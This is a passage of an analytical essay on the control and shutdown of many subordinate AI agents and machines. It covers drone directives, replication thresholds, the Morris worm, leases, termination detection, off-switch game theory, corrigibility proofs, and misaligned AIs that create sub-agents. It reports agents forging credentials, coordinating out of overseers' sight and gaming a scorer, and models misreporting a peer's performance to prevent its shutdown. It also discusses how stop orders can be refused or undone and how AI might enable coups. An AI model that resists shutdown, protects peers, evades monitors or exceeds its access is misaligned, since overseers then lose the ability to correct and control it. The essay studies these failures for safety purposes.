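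The number of weapons each drone carries limits the damage. A drone with one warhead can make one wrong attack, so 90 such drones, once disconnected, can make at most 90. An autonomous bomber could keep attacking until it ran out of bombs.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If the weapon cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

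The limits on time and area matter most when the link fails, because a drone can apply them without radio contact. If a drone may attack only within 20 minutes of launch, a fault can do at most 20 minutes of damage, even if no order gets through. A *lease*, a permission that expires unless the centre renews it, works the same way.

A time limit is probably more dependable than an area limit, because the enemy can deceive a drone about its position by sending false navigation signals. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists such spoofing as a possible cause of failure, along with jamming and degraded communications.

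None of this requires a drone to stop when it loses contact, and the rule on time and area lets it carry on within its limits. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive dealt with lost links more directly, in a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon was part of an unmanned craft and communications failed, it could still attack targets an operator had already selected but could not choose new ones. This rule would not have helped in the hospital example, because the commander had selected the hospital before the link failed.

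The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and unarmed craft, so it would not have covered the July agents even if they had belonged to the US military.

The policy may also be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be true of a jammed drone only until it loses its link.

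Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried about the update. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He has a point, since commanders have little use for weapons that might turn on their own troops. But reliability in this sense means the weapon does what the commander ordered at launch, so a reliable drone would also carry out an order the commander has since tried to withdraw.

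Distance can cut a machine off from its controller as thoroughly as jamming can. A radio signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

### Machines that copy themselves

Damage grows exponentially when destructive machines can make more machines. Suppose each one makes *R* copies before the centre removes it, and the centre manages to stop a share *p* of them before they copy themselves at all. Each machine then leaves *R*(1 − *p*) successors on average. The population shrinks only if this number is below 1, which means

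*p* > 1 − 1/*R*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people a vaccine has to protect. If *R* is 3, the centre has to stop more than two thirds of the machines in time. Suppose there are 100 machines and the centre stops 60% of each generation. The 40 that are left make 120 copies, and after ten generations there are about 620 machines. If better detection raises that share to 70%, the 30 that are left make 90 copies, and after ten generations there are about 35.

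This is a demanding standard for the monitors researchers have tested on language-model agents. If Dubey's cheap monitor caught self-copying agents as often as it caught failures (54%), it could contain them only if *R* stayed below about 2.2. At the 87% that Yang and colleagues' detector reached on unfaithful claims, the limit would be about 7.7. Both limits assume that the monitor catches agents before they first copy themselves, which neither test measured.

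The delay also affects *R*. A machine that makes a copy every ten minutes and runs for 30 minutes before the centre removes it has an *R* of 3. If the centre removes machines in less than ten minutes on average, *R* drops below 1 and the population shrinks, even if the centre never catches a machine before it starts copying.

So far we have assumed that the centre can stop the same share of machines however many there are. A real centre can stop only a limited number per minute, so it falls behind once there are too many. Suppose the number of destructive machines doubles every ten minutes and the centre can stop 10 a minute. With *N* machines, new ones appear at a rate of about 0.069*N* a minute, so the centre can reduce their number only if *N* is below 10/0.069, or about 144. If it starts when there are 100 machines, it will stop them all in about 17 minutes. If it starts ten minutes later,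 there are 200, and they multiply faster than it can stop them. It can then recover only by stopping many at once, for example by cutting off something they all need.

### The Morris worm

In the first famous outbreak on the internet, the correction had to travel through the system that was failing. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm had no command to destroy files. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though both numbers were partly guesswork.

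Morris had tried to limit the copying, according to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if the computer reported one. Because a programmer could protect a computer by making it always report a copy, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, and many machines crashed or became too slow to use.

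Switching off a computer killed the copies running on it, but the machine was still vulnerable when it restarted, so another computer could infect it again. To prevent this, people also had to close the openings the worm used.

Morris took only hours to see what was happening and decide to act. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. But the worm had clogged the route the message had to take, so it arrived too late to help. Some administrators had also disconnected their computers from the network for protection, which cut them off from advice sent by e-mail.

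Morris was in a worse position than most centres because he had no way to send his copies an order. He could only ask thousands of strangers to remove them. A built-in stop command sent over the same network might not have made the worm any easier to stop, because the worm was overloading that network. A centre's subordinates can also overload the systems it relies on without meaning to, as the July agents did when their traffic knocked out OpenAI's package service.

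### Replicators with no instructions of their own

A designer can also make copying depend on the centre from the start. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. His design has a constructor, which builds things from instructions, and a stored description of the whole machine. The constructor builds a new machine from the description, then copies the description into it. The offspring has everything it needs to reproduce, and so do its own offspring.

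Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on molecular manufacturing, proposed leaving out the stored description. In his *broadcast architecture* (*Self Replicating Systems and Molecular Manufacturing*, 1992), a central computer transmits instructions to many very small constructors. Each one carries out the current step and keeps no copy of the whole program, so the constructors stop building if the centre stops transmitting. They can still double in number each time the centre broadcasts the full sequence, so ten broadcasts turn one machine into 1,024.

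Merkle favoured the design mainly because simpler machines are easier to make, but it also has a safety benefit. A machine halts when it loses its link, so the centre doesn't have to reach it with an order to stop. A machine also can't pass a corrupted program on to its offspring, because it has no program of its own.

The design also concentrates risk, because a mistake in the broadcast reaches every machine at once, and an outsider who captures the transmitter controls them all. The machines must also have too little memory to record the broadcast, or they could replay it. For armed drones, the dependence on the broadcast that makes them safer is also a military weakness, because a jammer could stop the whole swarm.

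Many language-model agents already work somewhat like Merkle's constructors. An agent that must call a model on a company's servers for each step can do nothing once the company refuses its calls, even if copies of its files exist elsewhere. An agent that runs on an open model, which anyone can download, is closer to von Neumann's machine. If it can get hold of computers to run on, it can copy everything it needs onto them.

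### Probes beyond recall

Astronomers have argued about the extreme case, in which self-copying machines travel so far that no correction could catch up with them. The physicist Frank Tipler started the debate with *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980). He argued that a civilisation could send a probe to a nearby star, where it would build copies of itself from local material and send them on. Even at modest speeds, the probes would spread through the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age. Since no such probes have been found here, Tipler concluded that nobody else exists to build them.

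Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because it could not be sure of controlling what they became. Unchecked copying would be catastrophic within relatively few generations. A one-tonne probe and its descendants would need only about 126 doublings to match the combined mass of the Milky Way's stars, about 10⁴¹ kilograms.

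The makers could program every probe to stop after a certain number of copies. Sagan and Newman's worry is then that the program could be copied with errors. Most errors would break the probe, but an error that removed the limit would give that probe more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants would inherit the error. After 40 doublings, a single such probe would have about a trillion descendants, even if nearly all the other probes still obeyed the limit.

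Some later models suggest that copying errors would have the opposite effect. Axel Kowald argued in 2015, in *Why Is There No von Neumann Probe on Ceres?*, that errors could build up until the probes no longer worked, and that this could explain why we see none. This resembles the replication threshold, except that errors, rather than the centre, stop the probes. If each probe makes two copies and errors ruin more than half of them, the population dies out.

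In *Predator–prey Behaviour in Self-replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), Duncan Forgan modelled populations in which some probes change and begin to consume others for material. The original kind usually still survived in large numbers, so such predators would be an unreliable way to remove a population that had escaped its makers' control.

Both sides of this argument depend on copying errors being common enough to matter, but engineers can make undetected errors extremely rare. If each probe computes a 256-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the whole program, and does not start a copy whose checksum is wrong, a random error has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going undetected. If probes made 10³⁸ copies, enough to use up the mass of the Galaxy's stars, and every copy contained an error, the chance that even one would pass the check would be about 1 in 10³⁹.

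Random mutation is therefore a weak reason to expect a loss of control. The check can still fail, for example if a probe builds the checking hardware wrongly and its offspring inherit the fault. A perfect copy also preserves any mistake in the original design. A probe intelligent enough to handle an unfamiliar planet would presumably learn from experience, so its behaviour could change while its program stayed the same. The July agents changed their behaviour in this way within days, without any copying errors.

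## Stopping and recalling subordinates

A centre can ask a subordinate to stop, or it can force it to. If the centre asks, the subordinate carries out the order itself, so a worker can finish the file it is writing and a drone can pick a safe place to land. Recalling a drone is also a request, because the drone has to fly itself home. Force needs no cooperation, but every method can leave something running:

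| Method | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The agent's own actions | Programs and agents it started |
| Revoke its credentials | Access to systems that check them | Work that needs no login or uses a stolen one |
| Cut the network | Its effects on other machines | Work on its own machine |
| Cut the power | Everything on that machine | Anything it started elsewhere |

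During the July attack, neither company could use all four methods. Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials but could not end processes on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could end the processes, but the credentials the agents had taken stayed valid until Hugging Face replaced them. More generally, Reid and colleagues write that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them without outside help, but can no longer do so once other organisations' agents are involved.

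Revoking one agent's credentials also affects any other agent that shares them. In OpenAI's service for building agents, sub-agents inherit the main agent's tools and the credentials for them, so revoking those credentials to stop one sub-agent would probably cut off all the others.

### What orchestrators can do in current products

Anthropic's Claude Code has an experimental feature in which an orchestrator leads a team of agents that can message each other. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, when the orchestrator sends a sub-agent a shutdown request, the sub-agent can either approve it and exit or reject it with an explanation. The human user can stop a sub-agent without its approval by pressing a key.

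Letting a sub-agent refuse to stop can be sensible, since one halfway through changing a database may be the only agent with the information that stopping now would leave the database broken. But a destructive sub-agent can refuse too, and the guide describes no stronger command for the orchestrator to use.

The other leading products give the orchestrator more power, at least on paper:

| Product | What the orchestrator can do | Can the sub-agent decline? |
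|---|---|---|
| Claude Code teams | Message it, request shutdown | Yes |
| Claude Code sub-agents | Message, stop or resume it | No way described |
| OpenAI's agent service | Message, wait for or interrupt it | No way described |
| OpenAI's Codex | Steer it, stop it, close its thread | No way described |

The Codex entry comes from OpenAI's *Subagents*. In Codex, a user asks the main agent to take these actions. None of these documents reports how often the commands work on a sub-agent that is causing damage.

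Even a sub-agent that agrees to stop may not do so immediately. In a Claude Code team, it first finishes its current request or command, even if that command is deleting customer records. In one mode, a classifier meant to protect agents from harmful messages also reviews every message between them, including shutdown requests. If it blocks a shutdown request, the request never arrives, and a destructive sub-agent could keep running.

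A stopped agent may also start again. According to Anthropic, if the orchestrator stops a Claude Code sub-agent and later sends it a message, the sub-agent resumes its work with its full history. Another sub-agent with the messaging tool can also send that message, so a peer could undo the orchestrator's stop. If the user stopped the sub-agent, Claude Code rejects the message and notifies the sender that the agent was cancelled. Manus, another maker of AI agents, also lets a new message resume a stopped task.

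Being able to resume a stopped agent is useful in ordinary work, because a user who stops one by mistake loses nothing. But to stop a destructive agent for good, the central AI also has to prevent anyone else from resuming it. Software faults can also undo a stop. In 2026, Anthropic fixed one that silently cancelled a stop command if the background agent was restarting at the same moment.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

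If the centre in the example tree finds that a manager has turned destructive and ends its process, the manager's 10 sub-managers and 100 workers keep running, because they are separate processes and have received no instruction to stop. They are now *orphans*, processes that have outlasted the one that started them. If the centre's only record of them was in the manager's memory, the centre may have no list of what to stop next.

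Current products can produce orphans on a small scale. By default, Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents, up to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive session, each sub-agent waits for the ones it started to finish before it finishes itself. In some automated set-ups it does not wait, and a sub-agent that outlasts its parent reports to the main conversation instead. A sub-agent can also leave a command running after its turn ends. Anthropic's guide to teams explains how to find and close terminal sessions that remain open after a team has ended. One user complained on Cursor's forum, in *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, that a new process appeared for each sub-agent and stayed after the work had ended.

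The order in which the centre stops a branch matters. If it starts at the top, each parent's death creates orphans. If it starts at the bottom, a manager may notice that its workers have gone and start new ones. A safer procedure has three steps:

1. Take away every agent's ability to start others.
2. List all the agents that are running.
3. Stop them, in any order.

The central AI can make a branch easier to stop by setting it up in advance to run inside one container, an isolated environment that a single command can shut down with everything in it, though this works only for agents that stayed inside. Limiting the number of levels of sub-agents also helps. By default, Codex lets the main agent start sub-agents but doesn't let those start their own, so there is only one level to keep track of.

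### Getting the order to a thousand machines

Suppose the centre sends a stop order directly to 1,000 machines, and each has an independent 99% chance of receiving it. On average, 10 machines miss the order and keep running. The chance that all 1,000 receive it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Sending the order again makes it much more likely to reach every machine. If each of 1,000 machines has a 1% chance of missing any one attempt, the chance that a given machine misses two is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, so the chance of reaching all of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A third attempt raises it to 99.9%.

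These figures depend on the attempts being independent. If ten drones miss the first order because they are behind a hill, they will probably miss the second and third too. The centre then needs a different route, such as a relay drone on the other side of the hill.

An order passed down the tree needs three successful handovers, so each worker has about a 97% chance of receiving it, and about 30 workers miss it. Workers tend to miss it in groups, because each manager that doesn't get the order leaves 100 workers running. There is nearly a 10% chance that this happens to at least one of the ten managers.

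The central AI can ask each sub-agent to confirm a stop order, and can resend the order to any that don't reply. Resending is harmless because a sub-agent that has already stopped has nothing more to do. But a sub-agent that doesn't reply may have stopped, lost its connection or ignored the order, and a destructive one can send a false confirmation.

### Permission that runs out

With a *lease*, a machine stops unless a renewal message arrives. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across computers. Suppose each of the 1,000 machines has a 60-second lease that the centre keeps renewing. The centre can stop them all by no longer renewing the leases. Each lease then expires within 60 seconds of its last renewal, give or take small differences between clocks, even on machines the centre can no longer reach.

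A lease limits the damage a worker can do after the centre decides to stop it. With a one-minute lease, a worker that wrongly deletes 10 files a minute can delete at most 10 more. A lease would not have saved PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

The guarantee holds only if something outside the subordinate enforces the limit. If the agent checks its own lease, a destructive agent can ignore the result or change its clock. The server that runs the model could stop computing an agent's next steps once the lease has expired. On a drone, a separate timer could disable the weapon. The subordinates must also be unable to renew leases, which is a concern because the July agents forged administrator credentials.

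Leases also stop obedient machines when messages get lost. If the centre sent one renewal per term and 1% of renewals went missing, about 10 of the 1,000 machines would halt every minute. If it sent a renewal every 15 seconds, a machine would halt only after losing three in a row, which would happen to about six machines a day. But if the centre's transmitter failed, or an enemy jammed it, the whole fleet would stop within a minute. A longer term would tolerate longer interruptions but would also give a destructive machine more time.

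In a tree of agents, the delays can add up. Suppose each level leases permission to the level below for 60 seconds. When the centre stops renewing, a manager still has up to 60 seconds left and may renew a sub-manager's lease just before its own expires. The sub-manager can do the same for a worker, which may then keep going for up to three minutes after the centre's last renewal. To prevent this, each lease has to expire no later than the one above it. Agents whose parent has failed then stop when their leases run out, since the parent can't renew them.

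A lease also doesn't help if the centre fails to notice a problem. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the runs in June and would presumably have kept renewing them, most likely with automatic software. The centre could require sub-agents to pass a check before each renewal, but the lease would then stop a destructive sub-agent only if the check detected the problem.

Some products use a simpler time limit. When Codex starts a batch of workers, one for each row of a table, each worker gets 1,800 seconds by default. A worker can do a lot of damage in that time, but the limit prevents it from running indefinitely.

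### Knowing that everything has stopped

After OpenAI's teams reported shutting down all work on the July model's family, they took six more days to find another version still running. A central AI cannot confirm that all activity has stopped by checking each worker in turn. Suppose worker A correctly reports that it is idle. Worker B then gives A a new task, finishes its own, and correctly reports that it is idle too. The central AI concludes that everything has stopped while A is still working.

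Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten solved this problem in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980). In their method, every message that hands over work needs an acknowledgement, and the timing of that acknowledgement carries the information:

- When an idle machine receives work, the sender becomes its parent. The machine holds back its acknowledgement to the parent.
- If it receives more work in the meantime, it acknowledges that immediately.
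- Once it has finished its own work and has received acknowledgements for all the work it handed out, it acknowledges its parent and is free again.

Suppose the centre gives a job to a manager, which gives parts of it to workers A and B. B passes some of its part to A. A already has a parent, the manager, so it acknowledges B at once. B finishes and acknowledges the manager. The manager has finished its own work but must wait for A's acknowledgement. When A finishes, it acknowledges the manager, which then acknowledges the centre. The centre can now be sure that none of them is still working, although it never contacted A or B.

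The method needs only one extra message for each handover. If a machine crashes, the centre waits forever for its acknowledgement, which is safer than wrongly concluding that all work has stopped. But the method assumes that machines follow the rules and that work spreads only through messages it counts. The July agents passed work to each other on a message board that OpenAI was not watching, so the count could have reached zero while hundreds of agents were still working.

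Claude Code uses a partial version when a sub-agent waits for the results of the agents it started. OpenAI notes that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean the sub-agent has finished its task. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, explains that a stopped background agent may still be shutting down, so its tool waits for the work to exit and not just for the stop request to go through. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a sub-agent labelled "Stopped" is generally still running.

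Even a complete stop does not reverse damage such as a published secret or a deleted file that has no backup. A stop can also cause damage, for instance by interrupting a transfer after the money has left one account and before it reaches the other. Stolen credentials and changed programs keep working after the agent has gone, and so does any copy the agent made of itself elsewhere. New agents can also repeat the old behaviour, as they did when they rebuilt the message board that OpenAI had wiped.

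### Why an agent might accept the switch

A central AI can stop a subordinate by force only as long as the subordinate cannot prevent it. A capable agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) looks for conditions under which an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

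In their game, an agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. The action is worth *u* to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth zero. The human can judge *u*, but the agent has only a rough idea of it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action will gain $1,000 and a 40% chance that it will lose $1,000. Acting immediately is worth $200 on average. If the agent waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human approves the gain and blocks the loss, so waiting is worth $600 on average. An agent that is unsure what the human wants therefore benefits from the switch, because the human's decision gives it information.

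Real people make mistakes, and the usual model of this has the human approve an action with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where u is the action's value and β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is $1,000, the human approves an action worth $1,000 about 73% of the time and one that would lose $1,000 about 27% of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when an agent still prefers to wait. If its belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

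|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

The formula comes from comparing a gain of size *x* with a loss of the same size. The agent believes the gain is e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the loss, and the human blocks the loss e^(x/β) times as often as the gain. If the second ratio is larger, the human's interventions prevent more harm than they cause, so waiting is worth it. That holds for every *x* when 1/β is larger than 2μ/σ², which rearranges to the formula. When μ is negative, the result is a mirror image, and an agent beyond the threshold switches itself off instead of risking a mistaken approval.

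Suppose a worker is deciding whether to delete a batch of files. It expects the deletion to be worth $400, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and β is $1,000. The threshold is 1,000²/2,000, or $500, so the worker waits for approval. Later it learns more about the files and its standard deviation falls to $500, which lowers the threshold to $125. The worker then deletes the files without asking, although it still expects the deletion to be worth $400.

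So an agent becomes less corrigible as it grows more confident or sees its overseer as less reliable. That's awkward for a central AI that wants subordinates to be both capable and willing to defer. The game also assumes that the agent wants what the human wants and is only unsure what that is. The July agents wanted a passing mark, so under this theory they had no reason to wait for anyone's approval.

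### Two corrigible agents that will not wait

Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several agents and found that a group can be incorrigible even if each member would defer when alone. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one human manager can stop either one. Each agent can override the manager's switch and launch its campaign, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign.

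Each agent thinks that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and that the other is worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. β is also 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
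|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible by itself. Without the other campaign, it prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48.

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2's expected result is then 0.03 if it waits and 0.10 if it launches, so it launches too. This is the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice, yet both have lower expected results than when both were waiting.

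An agent launches instead of waiting so that the manager can't run only the other campaign, which the agent believes would lose money.

The single-agent formula also predicts this result if applied to what an agent *adds* to the other's action. When agent 2 launches, agent 1 adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this contribution to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the threshold is 0.16. Because the expected contribution is well above the threshold, agent 1 launches.

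Corrigibility carries over to multiple agents when the values of their actions are additive. If running both campaigns were worth the sum of their separate values, each agent would add its own campaign's value whatever the other did, so it would make the same choice as when it was alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but the result is fragile. With β and σ both 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits, because the threshold is 0.5. If acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 and stops waiting.

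This suggests that a central AI should give its subordinates jobs whose value doesn't depend on the other jobs, such as clearing a thousand unrelated folders. A thousand agents building one program are in a worse position, because the value of each piece depends on the others.

The example depends on a rather unreliable manager. The problem would disappear if the manager always chose the best option, because waiting would then only give the manager more options. The example also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. Communication could help them agree to wait, or help one deceive the other.

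Expectations can matter as much as incentives. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately, and either outcome is stable. Each will wait if it expects the other to wait, so a centre that both trust might be able to secure the better outcome.

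These results apply only if an agent can act without approval. If software outside the agents blocks every unapproved launch, the agents may still try to override the manager, but they cannot succeed.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent could obediently shut down and leave behind a sub-agent that refuses to. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015), which introduced the term in this sense, rules this out in its definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request or to cause its own shutdown, and makes sure that any sub-agents or successors it builds respect shutdown commands. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

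The clause about sub-agents matters in a deep tree because the centre itself starts only the ten managers. If those managers are corrigible and every subordinate starts only corrigible sub-agents, all 1,110 subordinates are corrigible. A single exception near the top removes that guarantee for every agent below it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an agent that meets all of these requirements, with a proof. The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no reward for the task can outweigh a higher goal. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned the goals imperfectly. The guarantee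 covers agents that start sub-agents, on three main assumptions:

- Every sub-agent inherits the five goals unchanged.
- The errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans stay below a known limit.
- The human is vigilant and switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. (Only the promise that the human benefits needs this.)

An attacker who rewrites a sub-agent's goals violates the first assumption. Nayebi shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary rewritten agent will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

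The guarantee is also impractical with many workers, because the agent satisfies its first goal only by waiting for approval of every action. If 1,000 workers each took one action a minute, someone would have to make 1,000 decisions a minute, which is more than even a vigilant human could manage.

The guarantee is also weak for long jobs. The proof requires large safety margins, and given how Nayebi builds them from the weights, the agent can meet them only if it values each round at less than an eleventh of the one before. If it values each round at a twelfth, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows about twelvefold per round. A limit of one in a million for the first round passes 100% by the seventh. The agent may still behave well after that, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

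The sub-agent requirement also covers only agents that an agent creates. OpenAI had launched all the agents that the July coordinators directed. An agent that recruits existing peers could meet the definition and still leave behind a group that carries on without it.

Some evidence suggests that agents may resist the shutdown of other agents. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues put leading models in situations where doing their task properly would lead to another model's shutdown. Some of the models tried to prevent it, for instance by misreporting the other model's performance, although nobody had told them to protect it. The researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. But a central AI that orders a sub-manager to evaluate its workers and shut down the bad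 ones creates much the same situation. It would be safer to have ordinary software that does not use a language model carry out the shutdown, and to base the decision on measurements that the sub-manager cannot change.

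## When the central AI is itself the danger

So far the central AI has been trying to stop its sub-agents from doing damage, but it could also want the damage. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with what people want, and a misaligned central AI could order its sub-agents to attack. Anything that weakens its control might then seem to protect people, because the attack may fail if the orders are garbled before they reach the sub-agents or the sub-agents refuse to follow them.

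How much protection this gives depends on how many machines the centre needs. If only 30% of 1,000 armed drones obey an order to attack, the centre still has 300 drones attacking. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research group Forethought, points out that past coups succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. Control over a fraction of a country's military machines might therefore be enough to seize power.

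Calling off an attack takes much better control than starting one. If the central AI recalls the 300 drones and 99% obey, three still attack. Morris faced a similar problem when he wanted to end the outbreak his worm had started. A hostile AI could face it too, for instance if its sub-agents began to destroy computers that it had meant to take over. Weak control then adds to the danger, because the attack continues after the attacker wants it to end.

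A misaligned AI that foresaw such problems might decide not to create powerful sub-agents at all.

### Why a misaligned AI might hold back

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the usual argument for fearing advanced AI to the AI itself. A very capable AI may have goals that conflict with its maker's, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. This is dangerous for the maker whether the maker is a person or another AI. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the computers its maker runs on, and the maker is too weak to stop it. (Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how an AI would act.)

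Giving the new AI the same goal may not help. If the goal is "make as many paper clips as *I* can", two AIs with that goal will compete for the same metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because developers usually have to reward an AI for what it does itself. An AI that got a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little.

An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose the paper-clip AI has come to value bending metal, and it trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted.

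Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys.

To pass on its learned goals, an AI would have to find them among the billions of numbers in its own model. The Löbian obstacle, a more formal version of the same difficulty, concerns when an AI can justify trusting a successor's reasoning.

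Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor (ensuring that it shares the AI's goals). He argues that recognising the risk is easiest and aligning a successor is hardest. If so, an AI would notice the danger before it could build a successor, and would wait until it could build one safely. He predicts that AI progress will level off around human ability if the AIs get to decide. Some other orders look more dangerous, but most would be likely only if alignment were easier than he thinks, in which case people could probably align AIs too.

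Salib first posted the argument in May 2023, when GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at AI research. Leading models are now much better at it and help develop their successors, apparently without holding back. But they do this because developers ask them to, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how an AI pursuing its own goals would act.

The opposing view is that more intelligence makes any goal easier to achieve. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like.

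### Why it might go ahead anyway

A central AI could avoid much of the risk by using exact copies of itself as sub-agents, since they start with the same learned goals. Salib replies that copies with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" are still rivals, and that large groups often behave in ways their members did not intend.

The evidence on copies is mixed. Anthropic's three agents ran the same model and sabotaged one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, even though each had its own task to pass. The difference is probably that only one of Anthropic's agents could succeed, whereas the July agents could share information about the scorer without making it less useful to themselves. Copies with compatible jobs may therefore pose little threat to a central AI.

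An AI's idea of itself may also be flexible. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* describes research by Douglas and colleagues, who found that a language model can identify with one running copy, the underlying model or a whole family of models. Even an unrelated conversation can change which of these it identifies with. The essay suggests that a swarm identity could have spread through the July message board. An agent that regards the whole swarm as itself would see no rivals in it, but a central AI could not rely on that identity lasting.

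PHASEONE10841 handed its research over to PHASEONE[big] with none of the caution Salib predicts. This is only a partial test of Salib's prediction, because both agents had the same task and a larger budget is not the same as greater intelligence.

A central AI could also test its sub-agents before trusting them, by running copies through thousands of invented situations. It could delete each copy when its job ends and block it from making more copies. It could improve its sub-agents in small steps and keep backups in case their goals changed. But a sub-agent might behave well only during tests, and if its goals had changed, it would have a reason to resist having the old ones restored. Salib points out that people face the same problems when they test AI.

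The difficulty varies between AIs, however. An AI with a simple, measurable goal could check a successor more easily than one with complicated values like ours. If so, AIs with values like ours may hold back longest, and they may also be the ones people have least reason to fear.

Competition can make even an untrustworthy sub-agent worth creating. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of reaching its goal alone, because its developers will probably replace it first. With powerful sub-agents its chance is 30%, so it does better by creating them, even though they turn against it in most of the other cases. If its chance alone were 60%, it would do better not to create them. An AI under pressure from its developers or from rival AIs is therefore more likely to take the risk.

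Salib thinks AIs might be better than people at avoiding such a race, because there may be only a few of them at first, they might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies could predict one another's plans. He also suggests they might sabotage human research to prevent stronger AIs from being built, which would itself be destructive.

Salib also accepts that people may build stronger systems whatever the existing AIs prefer, including by letting millions of human-level AIs coordinate freely. If a model refused to help build its successor, its developers would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. His argument gives some misaligned AIs a reason to delay, but only while waiting looks safer to them than acting.

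### Do swarms become more ambitious?

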